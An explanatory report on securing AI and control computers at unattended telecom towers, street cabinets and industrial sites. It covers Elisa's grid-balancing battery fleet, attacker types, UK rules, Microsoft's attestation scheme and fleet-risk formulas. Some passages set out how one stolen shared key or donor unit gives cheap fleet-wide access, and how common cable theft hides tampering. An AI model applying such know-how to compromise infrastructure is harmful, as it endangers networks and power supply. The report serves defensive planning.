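# Security of AI systems spread across telecom towers, street cabinets and remote industrial sites

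## What AI does at unattended sites and how such a site is built

Telecom, power and water companies keep much of their equipment at *unattended sites*, such as mobile towers, roadside broadband cabinets and electricity substations. The equipment runs day and night without permanent staff, and a technician visits for maintenance or when something breaks. A large operator can have thousands of these sites. A *fleet* is a group of one operator's sites that use the same equipment, software or central controller. The *central controller* is the software, usually in a data centre, that sends the fleet its commands, settings, software and AI models.

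Operators have begun to use AI in this equipment to decide when a tower should run on its batteries, to carry more data over the same radio spectrum, and to analyse video close to the camera. The computers sit in locked cabinets without guards, and many of them control physical equipment. Computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment are called *operational technology* (OT), as distinct from the office systems that hold documents and customer accounts.

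Two kinds of small industrial computer are common in OT. A *programmable logic controller* (PLC) controls equipment on site. It reads sensors, runs a fixed program many times a second, and switches pumps, valves or breakers. A *remote terminal unit* (RTU) sends the site's readings to a distant operator and carries out the operator's commands. Many modern products do both jobs.

An *attack surface* is the equipment and interfaces that an attacker can target, and it depends on the attacker's position. Someone on the internet can target the site's modem and whatever the central controller exposes. Someone who has opened the cabinet door can also target every socket, cable and memory chip inside.

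### One site, from the fence inwards

The equipment sits in a locked steel cabinet, a hut at the foot of a mast or a room in somebody else's building. Laimio, Keski-Heikkilä and colleagues (2025) used a working Telia base station in a dense urban area of southern Finland to test whether a tower's backup batteries could help balance the power grid. Their paper, *Mobile base station site as a virtual power plant for grid stability*, gives a good description of the equipment at the site.

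A rectifier converts grid electricity to the 48-volt direct current that telecom equipment runs on. The batteries sit on the same 48-volt line, so the radios keep running when the grid fails. The Telia site had eight lead-acid batteries storing a total of 12 kilowatt-hours, and it drew 3 to 5 kilowatts on average. At that draw, the batteries would last roughly two and a half to four hours. That is close to the Finnish rule, which requires most tower sites to keep basic coverage going for three hours and lets the higher-frequency layers switch off after 15 minutes.

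Sensors measured power use, temperature, grid frequency and battery charge, and a fan started when the site reached 21.6 °C. A small power controller ran the rectifier, much as a PLC runs the pumps in a pumping station. To connect the site to the outside world, the researchers installed an industrial computer with a 4G modem and linked it to the power controller by Ethernet cable. The computer served as both RTU and router.

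Laimio and colleagues point out that somebody has to visit a site to plug in that cable, or to install a separate control device, before the batteries can join such a scheme. A remote attacker cannot reach a power controller that has no network connection. Once the cable is plugged in, the central controller can reach the batteries, and so can anyone who takes over the central controller.

The Telia site had no AI computer. Where an operator adds one, it is typically a server with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. The server shares the enclosure, power supply and cooling with the site's other equipment.

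### From a measurement to a physical action

A control cycle follows the same order on all equipment. Sensors take readings, and a controller or gateway passes them to a model. The model outputs a result, such as a price forecast or a choice of setting. Software turns the result into a command, and a rectifier, valve or breaker carries it out. The next readings show the effect, and the cycle repeats.

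The Finnish researchers timed the second half of that cycle in April 2023. They sent a command over the 4G link to the industrial computer, which passed it to the power controller. The controller then started its built-in battery test, a maintenance function that takes the site off the grid. The site's grid draw began to fall 5 to 8 seconds after the command. After 7 to 10 seconds, the radios were running on batteries and only auxiliary equipment, such as cooling, was still using grid power. The researchers traced the delay largely to the power controller, which checks for new commands only at intervals. Returning the site fully to grid power took about a minute.

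People sent the commands in this test; no model was involved. The power controller would have treated a command from a model or an intruder the same way if it had arrived through the same interface. Adding AI to such a site means a model decides when to act. It also gives an attacker two more things to tamper with, the model and the readings it receives.

How quickly a job must be done determines whether a distant data centre can do it. The fastest reserve that Nordic grid operators buy must deliver its full effect within 1.3 seconds, and the Telia site was far too slow for it. A slower product, the automatic frequency restoration reserve, allows five minutes, which is ample time for a round trip to a central model. A 5G base station organises its transmissions in slots of a millisecond or less, so a model that helps with those has to run at the radio or very near it.

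### Where the model runs

Some models run on site. The clearest example on a tower is channel estimation, in which a base station works out how walls and movement have distorted a phone's signal so that it can decode it. Nokia, which makes base-station equipment, is developing AI for this with Deutsche Telekom. In a street cabinet, a local model might count cars on a camera feed and retime the traffic lights. At a pumping station, it might read vibration data and have the PLC stop a failing pump. Such sites can keep working when the link to the data centre fails, but the model is stored on site, where an intruder may be able to reach it.

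Other operators keep the model in a data centre and let the site carry out its commands. Elisa, a Finnish mobile operator, controls its tower batteries this way. Its software also runs the "sand battery" at Pornainen, Finland, an industrial heat store that feeds a district-heating network. According to the manufacturer, Polar Night Energy, Elisa's system automatically finds the hours when heating the sand with electricity pays best, and the store draws more or less power as the grid requires. Roadside broadband cabinets with backup batteries could join a similar scheme. None of these sites needs AI hardware or holds a model that a thief could steal, but one model commands them all.

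An operator can also rent out spare computing capacity at the site, so that other companies' software runs beside the operator's own. Nokia held a demonstration with T-Mobile US and the chip maker Nvidia at a sports venue, which, unlike a rural tower, has staff. Nokia ran its radio software on site together with a video-analysis product that counted cars in the car park. A delivery-robot company also ran its perception and voice models there and got responses about twice as fast as from the cloud.

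The closest example to a street-cabinet deployment is the network of the American cable operator Comcast. TelecomTV's *Nvidia plots AI grids with operators, partners* quotes the company's claim that the network's nodes, "smart amplifiers" and gateways can support AI at scale. The GPUs would probably go somewhere with more space, and ABI Research's *NVIDIA Launches AI Grid Initiative with AT&T, Comcast, and Other Major Telcos* counts about 200 Comcast computing locations that could house them. A hypothetical industrial example is a port with a private 5G network, where the computer that runs the radios also analyses the crane cameras' footage for the port company.

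### Elisa's base-station batteries

Finnish law already required Elisa to keep backup batteries at its base stations, where they sat idle except during power cuts. Elisa's idea was to use them to trade on the electricity market. A *virtual power plant* is a set of small batteries that one controller runs as if it were a single power station. It needs many sites because the minimum offer on the Finnish fast-reserve market is one megawatt, which Laimio and colleagues estimate takes around 300 base stations.

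Elisa tried the system at 200 base stations in 2022, and that summer Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator, approved it for the automatic frequency restoration reserve. Elisa then began replacing lead-acid batteries with lithium-ion ones, which withstand constant charging and discharging better.

According to Elisa, the software works in three layers. The top layer is a planner that runs thousands of simulations on electricity market data to set how much battery capacity goes to grid balancing and how much to saving the company money by buying power when it is cheap. The middle layer supervises the flow of electricity and the condition of the equipment, including battery ageing. The lowest layer picks the individual sites. The grid operator sends a request every few seconds, and the software chooses which of the thousands of power units to adjust.

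Each site is then in one of three modes. By default, it takes power from the grid and does not use the battery. When the grid is short of power, the site runs entirely on its battery. When the grid has too much power, the site runs its radios from the grid and also charges the battery. The system relies on forecasting and optimisation, and Elisa describes no use of a language model.

The figures for the system's size come from the company itself. Elisa's *Distributed Energy Storage Solution* (2023), a presentation to network engineers, gives 2,100 sites and 150 megawatt-hours. Its timeline shows the lithium rollout still under way that year, so the figures may describe the planned system. *Case Elisa*, an undated customer story from the group's software arm, Elisa Industriq, gives similar figures of over 2,000 sites and about 150 megawatt-hours. If these figures are right, an average site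 stores around 70 kilowatt-hours, about six times as much as the Telia site with its lead-acid batteries.

Elisa's claims about backup time vary more. The company has cited nine hours and an average of six hours, while Elisa Industriq's *From Backup Batteries to Payback* cites up to 24. Part of the spread must come from the trading, since a battery used for trading is seldom full. The 2023 slides put the average charge at 60 to 70 per cent, with a minimum level below which trading stops to keep the remaining charge for power cuts. An intruder who lowered this safety limit across a hijacked fleet could weaken the phone network and the power grid together.

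The financial claims are the company's own as well. Elisa Industriq says that savings and new revenue together equal half of the radio network's electricity bill, and according to its product page, the batteries pay for themselves in one to three years. The strongest outside evidence is Fingrid's approval, which means the system met the technical requirements of a reserve market. The Telia experiment supports the principle, but it covered only one site, which belonged to a competitor, and it provides no evidence about Elisa's totals.

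Elisa now sells the system as Gridle. DNA Tower Finland used it to connect its base-station batteries to the reserve market (Elisa Industriq, 2025). Vantage Towers in Spain agreed in February 2026 to start with selected sites (Elisa Industriq, 2026), and Elisa's Estonian network had followed by June (TelecomDrive, *Elisa Estonia Selects Industriq to Strengthen Network Resilience*, 2026). The software has also spread to home batteries and to three grid-scale battery contracts totalling 22 megawatts, which Elisa Industriq (2026) announced in March. A flaw in Gridle could therefore affect several fleets with different owners.

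### How far AI-RAN and AI grids had got by late 2026

A radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects to phones. It consists of the antennas, the radios and the computers that support them. In an *AI-RAN*, those computers also use AI for radio work or host AI for other purposes. Nvidia promotes AI-RAN, and in March 2026 it added a broader term, the *AI grid*, for linked AI computers at network sites of any kind.

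AI-RAN and distributed AI infrastructure are less widespread than the headlines suggest. *Nvidia boasts greater AI-RAN and AI factory traction with telcos* (Le Maistre, 2026) lists Deutsche Telekom, Elisa, Orange and BT among the operators making progress with AI-RAN, and *Bullish Nvidia proclaims AI-RAN work with Nokia as EMEA telcos pile in* (Blackman, 2026) adds nine operators in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that are working on distributed AI infrastructure.

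In July 2026, Nokia announced what it calls the first commercial AI-RAN platform, which made AI-RAN a product that operators can order. By the autumn, only a handful of tests had run in live networks. Nokia reported in October that Elisa had run voice, mobile data and video analysis at the same time on one AI-RAN platform in its 5G network in Helsinki. T-Mobile US made what Nvidia describes as the world's first live AI-RAN call from a site in Bellevue, Washington, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia updates on AI-RAN telco projects at Berlin event*. A further eight operators, including A1 Group, Chunghwa Telecom and Zain Saudi, were at the stage of proofs of concept or live trials when Nokia listed them in September.

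In Deutsche Telekom's laboratory tests, AI-based channel estimation typically raised uplink throughput (the data rate from phone to tower) by 10 to 15 per cent. Field validation was still to come. BT was preparing a live trial in Birmingham for 2027, Orange planned tests in the laboratory and in real network conditions, and Elisa expected to spread its equipment over more locations and to evaluate commercial services in 2027.

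AI grids had got further, mainly because they do not need towers. AT&T was live at six regional data centres in the United States by the spring of 2026, according to ABI Research. Customers' camera feeds travel to the nearest of the six, where GPUs analyse them for security and operational problems. Comcast was running a field trial, and Charter, another cable company, was testing graphics rendering for film studios. Atri writes in Nvidia's announcement, *NVIDIA, Telecom Leaders Build AI Grids to Optimize Inference on Distributed Networks*, that many operators are starting with wired sites they already have. The announcement's much-quoted figure of about 100,000 "distributed network data centers" covers regional hubs, mobile switching offices and central offices, which are buildings, often large ones, rather than cabinets at the foot of a mast.

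Some doubt that the GPUs will ever move further out. AT&T has ruled out cell sites for now. ABI Research judged GPUs at cell sites "not viable" at this stage because hardware, cooling and site upgrades are expensive, and it is unclear whether the GPUs would be used enough to recover the cost. It also pointed to earlier attempts to sell computing at the edge of telecom networks, such as MobileEdgeX and Ericsson's Edge Gravity, which failed for lack of customers. A nearby server does little to speed up a chatbot, since most of the delay comes from the computing rather than the network. ABI expects robots, vehicles and live video to need nearby computing, but not until the medium term. TelecomTV was more positive about the AI grid as a whole, but it also called the business case "yet to be proven".

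The field calls and the commercial platform, which came after ABI's assessment, showed that a radio and an AI workload can share a computer, but not who would pay for the AI workload, which was ABI's question. This objection is weaker where the AI serves the radio itself, because the operator is then its own customer and gains by carrying more traffic over spectrum it has already paid for. Nokia claims an improvement of more than 20 per cent in spectral efficiency so far. The objection does not apply to central control of batteries, because the site needs no GPU. On the public evidence, someone who broke into a tower at the end of 2026 would therefore have been far more likely to find an ordinary power controller taking commands from a model somewhere else than a GPU with a model on it.

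## Who might attack and what physical access to assume

Most people who physically attack telecom equipment want the metal, but operators also have to plan for the few who want the computers. Operators start with a *threat model*, which states who may attack, what those people want, what they can reach and what the operator assumes is safe. The owner of a street cabinet cannot assume the cabinet is safe in the way a data-centre operator can usually assume the building is.

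### Four kinds of attacker

A thief or vandal needs hardly any skill, money or time. *Critical infrastructure attacks, criminal law*, by the Texas prosecutor Tharp, describes an attack in Waxahachie, Texas, on 23 June 2025. Charter's technicians responded to an outage at 5:33 a.m. and found severed lines with a cutting tool abandoned nearby. More than 10,000 homes and almost 100 businesses lost their internet connection, and service did not return until almost 9 p.m. A thief of this kind would probably ignore a computer in a cabinet, but might take one that contains a GPU, which is easier to carry than a length of cable and probably easier to sell.

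A contractor or other insider already has a key and knows which cable goes where. They may act for a bribe or out of a grudge, but an honest technician can also compromise the equipment unknowingly by plugging in an infected laptop. An ordinary maintenance visit gives them an hour or more alone with the equipment. In its *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology calls outside firms that administer networks "prime targets" because they often have privileged access to several networks. The department had remote administration in mind, but the same reasoning applies to a maintenance firm that holds the keys to several companies' cabinets.

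Criminal groups want money, which they can get from ransoms, stolen customer data or selling access to others. They can buy tools and hire skills, and they may spend weeks on a target, but only while the likely payoff exceeds the cost. They therefore tend to favour attacks they can carry out remotely and repeat across many sites. An attacker can also work alone. In the 2021 T-Mobile breach, a single hacker reached customer data within weeks, apparently through test equipment that the company had left exposed to the internet, and the personal data of nearly 50 million customers was compromised.

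A state intelligence or military service may want to listen in, or to gain a foothold now so that it can cause a blackout later. It has the most skill and money of the four, and it can wait for years. It can buy the same model of computer that stands in the cabinet and practise on it. The UK government's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026) reports that one hacking campaign, Salt Typhoon, which Western governments attribute to China, reached more than 80 countries. No service could operate on that scale by opening cabinets. Sending an agent to a site risks arrest, so it makes sense mainly where remote attacks have failed or where one device gives access to something much larger.

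AI is making remote attacks easier for all of these attackers. The UK government warns that they can use it to find network vulnerabilities automatically and identify valuable targets faster. AI is little help in physically opening a cabinet, but that has never required much expertise.

### What the theft figures count

The largest recent count of theft and vandalism comes from the United States, where USTelecom's *Protecting Critical Communications Infrastructure* (2026), a trade association's survey of internet providers, reports 18,327 incidents in 2025, about 50 a day and 59 per cent more than in 2024. They affected 11.8 million customers, or roughly 640 per incident. California and Texas accounted for more than half.

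*Fourth Summit Underscores Consumer Costs, Public Safety Risks* (2026), published by the cable industry's association, NCTA, gives the same totals and adds an economist's estimate that the outages cost society between $294 million and $1.47 billion, or about $16,000 to $80,000 per incident. Some thieves mistakenly cut fibre-optic lines, which contain no copper. *Thieves are targeting the world's copper. This phone company is fighting back* (Ruwitch, 2026) lists phone poles, streetlights and electric-car chargers among the places where thieves find the metal. Much of this damage is therefore done to cable in the open by thieves who never touch a computer.

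Both associations are campaigning for tougher penalties, and a survey's totals can rise because more companies answer it. The totals are still a useful guide to scale, since operators can easily recognise a cut cable. But USTelecom gives no separate figures for arson, opened cabinets or altered computers.

Nigerian figures come closer to a count of break-ins. The Guardian Nigeria's *Vandalism* reports that thieves took 656 generators and batteries from telecom operators in 2025. That equipment normally stands inside a tower's compound, so the thieves must usually have got past the fence, often to within a few steps of the electronics. The newspaper also quotes a telecom expert who says fibre cuts averaged 1,100 a week in late 2025.

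British companies must report significant security compromises to Ofcom, the telecoms regulator. In the latest year covered, they sent 616 reports about resilience, down from 1,518 the year before, and only 9 about cyber incidents, but neither number is a count of break-ins. Ofcom links much of the fall in resilience reports to the replacement of the old copper telephone network. It is also investigating whether the nine reports reflect the true number of cyber incidents, and it planned to consult on the reporting thresholds in 2026.

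The public figures show a great deal of damage but almost nothing about tampering. It is unclear from them whether tampering is rare or just goes unnoticed. It could go unnoticed because an altered computer can keep doing its job, whereas a site without its batteries soon fails.

The cause of even an obvious outage may be disputed. *Iranian hacker group claims responsibility for Dallas internet outage* (Castillo, 2026) reports that a group linked to Iran claimed to have knocked out AT&T's service in parts of the city for hours on 7 September 2026. AT&T blamed cable theft. Its account is more likely, since USTelecom counted 441 incidents in Dallas in 2025 and a hacking group can claim outages it didn't cause. But where cable theft is this common, an intruder can more easily take a cabinet offline without arousing suspicion.

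In June 2026 a commissioner of the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, called copper theft an "onramp" to more serious attacks and warned that rural areas were especially exposed. USTelecom attributes the rise in theft to copper prices, lax scrap dealers and weak penalties. Its figures have no category for thefts that led to a hacked computer, so they cannot be used to test the commissioner's view.

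### How close the attacker gets

An attacker's skill matters less if they cannot reach the equipment. The table lists six levels of physical access and compares the protection a guarded data centre normally provides with the situation at a typical unattended site.

| Access | What it allows | Guarded data centre | Unattended site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote only | Attacking anything with a network connection | Firewalls, and staff who watch the network day and night | Similar firewalls if the operator installs them, plus a modem at every site to configure and update |
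| Near the site | Cutting cables, jamming radio links, changing what cameras and sensors pick up | A fence, patrols and distance from the road | The public pavement may run right past the door |
| Cabinet open for minutes | Plugging in a device, pressing reset, photographing labels | Guards, badge checks, cameras and locked racks | A lock and perhaps a door alarm |
| Device taken away | Weeks of work on its chips and storage in a workshop | Staff check equipment that leaves the building | Nobody is there to stop it |
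| Device taken, altered and returned | A modified computer running on the operator's network | The intruder has to pass the guards again, and staff check what comes in | The same lock, a second time |
| Authorised visitor with keys | Any of the above, without forcing a lock | An escort, a visitor log and access to certain racks only | The visitor works alone |

Data centres and field sites differ least in their exposure to remote attacks, since a badly configured modem is dangerous at either and guards don't help. The difference grows quickly as an attacker moves from the pavement outside to the equipment itself. An intruder in a data centre has to avoid people the whole time, while someone at a street cabinet only has to finish before anyone arrives.

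Taking the device away gives the attacker far more time, but it alerts the operator, who can cancel the device's passwords and keys. Returning an altered device is harder, because the attacker must get it working again and get the central controller to accept it. A well-funded attacker could shorten the job by preparing a duplicate in advance and swapping it for the original in a single visit.

Key holders do not have to progress through these levels. Data centres also have dishonest employees, but colleagues and cameras are nearby. At a remote site, the only record of a visit may come from the door sensor, which does not show what the visitor did inside.

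The Nigerian thefts suggest that operators should assume the loss of whole devices at any unattended site, even where they have no reason to expect a spy. Planning for an attacker who alters a device and returns it costs more, and makes most sense where the device can influence other sites or holds something the attacker could not get more easily online.

### What the UK allows at the roadside

Britain's Electronic Communications (Security Measures) Regulations 2022 require operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to identify and reduce the risks to each function of a network, taking into account where the equipment stands. Operators must record these risks in writing at least once a year. They must also find an appropriate location for any equipment that performs a *security critical function*, meaning one whose operation is likely to have a material impact on the whole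 network or a material part of it.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026) sets out the details. The government laid it before Parliament in June 2026, and either House had 40 days to reject it. The final version followed on 14 July. The code is guidance, so an operator may meet its legal duties in another way, and fines are for breaking the underlying law rather than the code. But Ofcom can demand an explanation if it reasonably suspects an operator is not following the code, and both Ofcom and the courts must take the relevant provisions into account.

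The code applies to public telecom providers with a relevant turnover of at least £50 million. It does not bind smaller providers or a port with a private 5G network, though they may choose to follow it.

The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), a log of changes to the code, shows that the revision gives more weight to physical access. Operators "shall" now consider physical security and the trustworthiness of staff. The code used to define an attack surface from a given "logical location", meaning a position on the network. The revision drops the word "logical", so the definition now plainly covers someone standing at a street cabinet.

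The code uses the term *exposed edge* for equipment within easy reach of an attacker. It covers equipment on customers' premises, equipment that customers' devices can address directly, and physically vulnerable equipment, such as anything in a roadside cabinet or attached to street furniture. Base stations normally count, as does the cabinet equipment that connects homes to broadband.

Exposed-edge equipment must not hold sensitive data or perform security-critical functions. The largest operators had until March 2024 to comply and medium-sized ones until March 2025. Operators must also separate the edge from critical functions, prevent edge equipment from disrupting the core network, and ensure that an attack on parts of the edge does not cause a significant incident. The government strongly encourages *secure boot*, in which a device checks or records its software as it starts, so that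 an operator can return a hacked device to a known state without replacing it.

Where an operator cannot guarantee physical security, servers that run several network functions as software must also encrypt their stored data. Operators must not place *network oversight functions*, the systems that supervise and control critical network functions, at these sites.

Under these rules, whether an AI model can run in a tower or cabinet depends on how much of the network it can affect. The code treats automation as a likely security critical function, especially where it can influence all or a large part of the network. A model that estimates radio channels at one tower should usually be acceptable there, but one that adjusts hundreds of towers belongs in a secure building. So would a British equivalent of Elisa's battery controller if it could cut backup power across a whole region.

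The code's rules can conflict for one of its own examples, the *small cell*, a low-power base station that often hangs on a lamp post. A small cell can be a security critical function if its failure would leave a material part of the network without coverage or capacity. But equipment on street furniture is part of the exposed edge, which must not perform security critical functions. An operator in that position would have to add enough overlapping coverage to make the cell less important, or justify the arrangement to Ofcom.

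In August 2025, the government proposed going further by adding equipment "in shared sites" to the code's examples of physically vulnerable equipment. A significant number of the 30 consultation responses objected that the term was undefined and might cover secure data centres where several companies rent space, at considerable cost. The government dropped the phrase before the new code took effect. The code instead recommends that operators assess the risk of unauthorised access at shared sites and reduce it appropriately.

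The change is limited because the rules on encryption and oversight functions still mention shared data centres and exchanges as places where an operator may be unable to guarantee physical security. The general ban on critical functions at the exposed edge therefore does not apply to a company that puts GPUs in a rented exchange, but the company must still encrypt the data stored on those servers if it cannot guarantee the building's physical security.

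### Microsoft's alternative

The British approach is to keep valuable things away from the roadside. That is difficult with AI, because the computer running a model needs the model itself and usually some secret keys. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, published in September 2026, accepts that these will be on site and focuses on when to release them to the computer.

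Microsoft assumes attackers may have physical access to the device, copy the model or tamper with the data the model uses. It also assumes some sites will lose their connection. A disconnected site cannot receive warnings or permission cancellations from the cloud, so it has to check and enforce the rules locally.

Before a device receives a model or a key, it must pass two checks. One is *attestation*, signed evidence from the device about the software and hardware it is running. The other is *provenance*, evidence of where a model or other file came from and how it was built. Both are needed because the device could be secure but load a poisoned model, or be hacked while running a sound one. Permission is temporary and ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state.

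Microsoft would also limit the model to recommending actions, which a separate program with fixed rules would allow or block. Dangerous or irreversible actions would need independent approval, an interlock or a fail-safe design. The UK code takes a milder approach, telling operators to check that automated systems produce the expected outputs and to consider how easily staff could return to manual control.

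The two documents address different relationships. Microsoft is mainly concerned with a model provider whose product runs on a customer's equipment, perhaps in a staffed hospital or factory. A telecom company may own both the cabinet and the model, and its concern is a stranger who can reach the cabinet from the street. Attestation helps in both cases, but it is better at detecting altered software than at detecting someone probing the circuit board. Microsoft acknowledges this by leaving "what measurement cannot see" to physical controls. A street cabinet lacks those controls, and chipmakers often exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. Microsoft offers no test results for its design, so the case for it rests on the reasoning.

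The UK code makes a small allowance for Microsoft's method. Under the code, separating critical functions from the edge may become unnecessary once cryptography can protect the data and functions concerned, but the rule against placing critical functions at the edge has no such exception.

### A threat model for one street cabinet

In a hypothetical example, a computer in a cabinet at a road junction counts cars on a camera feed and sends the traffic-light controller requests to change its timings. A telecom company runs 300 such cabinets for the city, all with the same equipment and managed by one central controller.

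The operator first lists what it has to protect. The computer itself has some resale value. The car-counting model is probably worth little because similar ones are easy to obtain, though a company's proprietary model would be worth more. The footage may show faces and number plates, so deleting it on site and sending only the counts would be safer. An attacker would also value the ability to change the lights. The secret key that the computer uses to identify itself to the central controller may be the most useful to an attacker, since anyone who copied it could pose as the site.

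Attackers differ in the physical access they can expect. A thief forces the cabinet door and takes the computer, while a contractor opens the door with a key. A criminal group attacks over the internet but might also buy the stolen computer from the thief, so the person who breaks the lock does not need the skill to exploit what is inside. A state service could swap in a duplicate if the junction mattered enough, perhaps because it is outside an embassy.

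The operator then writes down what it is relying on:

1. Someone will arrive before an intruder has finished.
2. Nobody can extract the key from a stolen computer.
3. The key gives access to this site's data and commands only.
4. The central controller will reject a computer that returns altered.
5. The traffic-light controller will refuse dangerous combinations, such as green in all directions, whatever the AI computer requests.
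6. People with cabinet keys will do only the work they came for.

Even if a door alarm works perfectly, a technician may arrive too late to stop a theft. If an intruder needs ten minutes to force the door and unscrew the computer, and the nearest technician is 40 minutes away, the intruder has half an hour to spare. In Waxahachie, the technicians found only the tool. A stronger lock might add a few minutes, but the lock and alarm are mainly useful because they alert the operator to the break-in, who can then cancel the computer's key.

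After that, the operator depends on the second assumption, because its security rests on how well the hardware protects the key. The operator can make the third assumption true itself by giving every computer a different key with narrow permissions, so that a thief who extracts one gets access to only one junction.

The fourth assumption is most likely to fail when something else has gone wrong. If somebody cuts the cable and the cabinet stays offline for fifteen hours, the operator has an innocent explanation for the silence and may not look further when the computer reconnects. The UK code requires an alarm when equipment stops sending logs, but staff in a city with daily cable thefts will learn to expect a cut cable. It would be safer to withhold new keys from any computer returning from an unexplained silence until it has passed attestation and someone has checked the door record.

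Under that rule, if permission to run the model lasts only twelve hours, the fifteen-hour cut shuts down the car counter even though nobody has attacked the site. A week-long permission would avoid this, but a thief could then run the model for up to a week. For this cabinet the shorter period is better, because the lights can return to fixed timings. An operator whose model keeps a remote pumping station running might reasonably choose the longer one.

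The fifth assumption holds only if the traffic-light controller enforces its own limits and does not let the AI computer change them. The sixth is the hardest to check remotely. Under the UK code, operators compare access logs with job tickets, which should reveal a visit that nobody ordered. This check would not catch a technician who has a valid ticket to replace a fan and also copies the storage drive.

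## How risk adds up across many sites compared with one data centre

Even if an intrusion is unlikely at any one cabinet, one is likely somewhere in a large fleet. The damage depends mostly on whether what the intruder takes from one site also works at the others.

### From one site to a fleet

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker gains control of the equipment at a given site during a year, and let *N* be the number of sites. Each site has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting through the year without an intrusion. If what happens at one site has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them get through is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one intrusion is whatever remains:

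1 − (1 − p)^N

The expected number of intrusions in a year is simply *Np*.

Elisa's figure of 2,100 battery sites is a realistic value for *N*. *p* cannot be estimated from the public theft figures, so the 0.1 per cent a year used here is only an illustration. At that rate, an average site would have one intrusion every thousand years, but the operator would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one intrusion in any given year and should expect an average of 2.1 a year.

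Suppose a data centre runs the same service, has the same 0.1 per cent chance of an intrusion in any given year, and loses everything if one succeeds. On average, it loses the same share of its service as the fleet does, but each year it loses either everything or nothing. The fleet would lose ten or more sites in a single year less than once in 10,000 years. In most years it loses between one and four, and an operator can budget for losses that small and regular.

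### When sites fail together

Real fleets seldom have that independence. Their sites run the same software, often on the same hardware, and may hold the same passwords. Let *c* be the chance that, in a year with at least one intrusion, the attacker goes on to take the whole fleet. The expected loss becomes:

(1 − c) × Np + c × N × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The part before the plus sign covers years in which intrusions stay where they began, and the part after it covers years in which one spreads to every site. With *c* at 5 per cent, the two parts come to 2.0 and 92.2 sites, so the expected loss rises from 2.1 sites a year to about 94. No actual year would look like this average, because the operator would lose a handful of sites or none in roughly 22 years out of 23 and all 2,100 in the other.

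Reliability engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several components at once, such as the loss of a power cable that feeds two backup pumps. Anything the components share can make them vulnerable, including their design, installation or maintenance. Engineers usually measure this with the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures caused by events that disable the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. In the worked example the beta factor is about 98 per cent, even though intrusions become fleet-wide in only 5 per cent of the years in which they occur.

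Insurers face the same problem across their customers. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, describe the same starting model, in which each of a number of computers has a probability of loss. They explain that a flaw in standard software exposes many firms to the same threat, which makes very large combined losses more likely than if losses were independent.

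Böhme and colleagues also doubt that probability is always the right tool. It suits opportunistic attackers, who try many targets and succeed with a few. For an attacker who has picked a victim, they prefer worst-case estimates and game theory. A competent intruder will look for the component that all the sites share, so an operator worried about a state intelligence service should assume that *c* is close to 1 wherever a usable shared secret exists.

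The result also depends on the definition of *c*. If the 5 per cent applied to each intrusion, a year with several intrusions would give the attacker several chances, and the expected loss would be about 211 sites. The formula also leaves out attacks that begin at the central controller and bypass the cabinets. Each percentage point of annual risk from such attacks adds at most 21 sites to the expected loss.

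### What changes p and what changes c

Better locks, door alarms and a modem unreachable from the public internet lower *p*. Lowering *c* means reducing what the sites share, or what an intruder can do with it. Separate keys with narrow permissions do this, as in the street-cabinet example, and so does blocking connections between sites.

For a large fleet, money is usually better spent on reducing *c*. In the example, halving *p* cuts the expected loss from 94 sites to 69, because an intrusion somewhere remains more likely than not, while halving *c* cuts it to 48. For a small operator, reducing *p* helps more. With 20 sites, the chance of any intrusion in a year is only 2 per cent, and halving *p* halves the expected loss, while halving *c* reduces it by about a quarter.

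Some choices lower one of the two numbers but raise the other. If an operator buys one brand of modem for every site, its staff can learn it well and patch it quickly, which lowers *p*. But a flaw in that modem exposes every site, which raises *c*. Buying from two vendors adds maintenance work and may bring less independence than the operator hopes, since different products can contain the same open-source code. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026), which models two layers of encryption that can fail together, cites evidence from the computer scientists Knight and Leveson of high rates of common-cause failure in software.

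Giving each site separate keys does not limit the loss from model theft if every site runs the same model. An attacker who extracts one copy has the model, however well the operator protects the other 2,099. For model theft, *c* is therefore effectively 1, and the relevant risk is the 88 per cent chance of at least one intrusion, provided the intruder can get the model out of the hardware. This is a good reason to keep a valuable model off the sites altogether, as Elisa does with its battery software.

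### Whether physical attacks scale

Security assessments often treat physical attacks as a minor risk because somebody has to travel to each target. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for car cybersecurity, gives three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) shows that two of them give the lowest rating to every attack that needs physical access. Under those two methods, reading a fleet-wide key through an open debug port (a socket for testing the electronics) gets the same rating as extracting a key from a tested security chip.

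The attacker's cost per site is a better test. Let *F* be the cost of working out the attack, *V* the cost of breaking into one cabinet, and *R* the cost of attacking one more site remotely with a stolen secret. An attacker wants to control *k* sites. If every site has its own secrets, the cost per site is:

F/k + V

If one opened cabinet yields a secret that works everywhere, the attacker pays for a single break-in and does the rest remotely. The cost per site is then:

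(F + V + (k − 1) × R) / k

If *F* is $50,000, *V* is $500 and *R* is $1, taking over all 2,100 sites costs about $524 per site with separate secrets and $25 with a shared one. These prices are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. However large the fleet, the cost per site with separate secrets never falls below *V*, the price of a break-in.

The difference is larger than the financial cost suggests, because every visit also carries a risk of arrest. If that risk is 1 per cent per visit, an attacker has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 visits without being arrested and almost no chance of completing 2,100. Copper thieves in the United States make thousands of visits a year, but many separate thieves share the risk, and stealing one cable does not help them steal the next.

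An attacker can avoid most of these visits if the manufacturer put the same secret in every unit. They don't need to visit any site to get the secret, because they can buy a unit of the same type and take it apart in their own time. Breier and Hou use the term "donor unit" for this approach.

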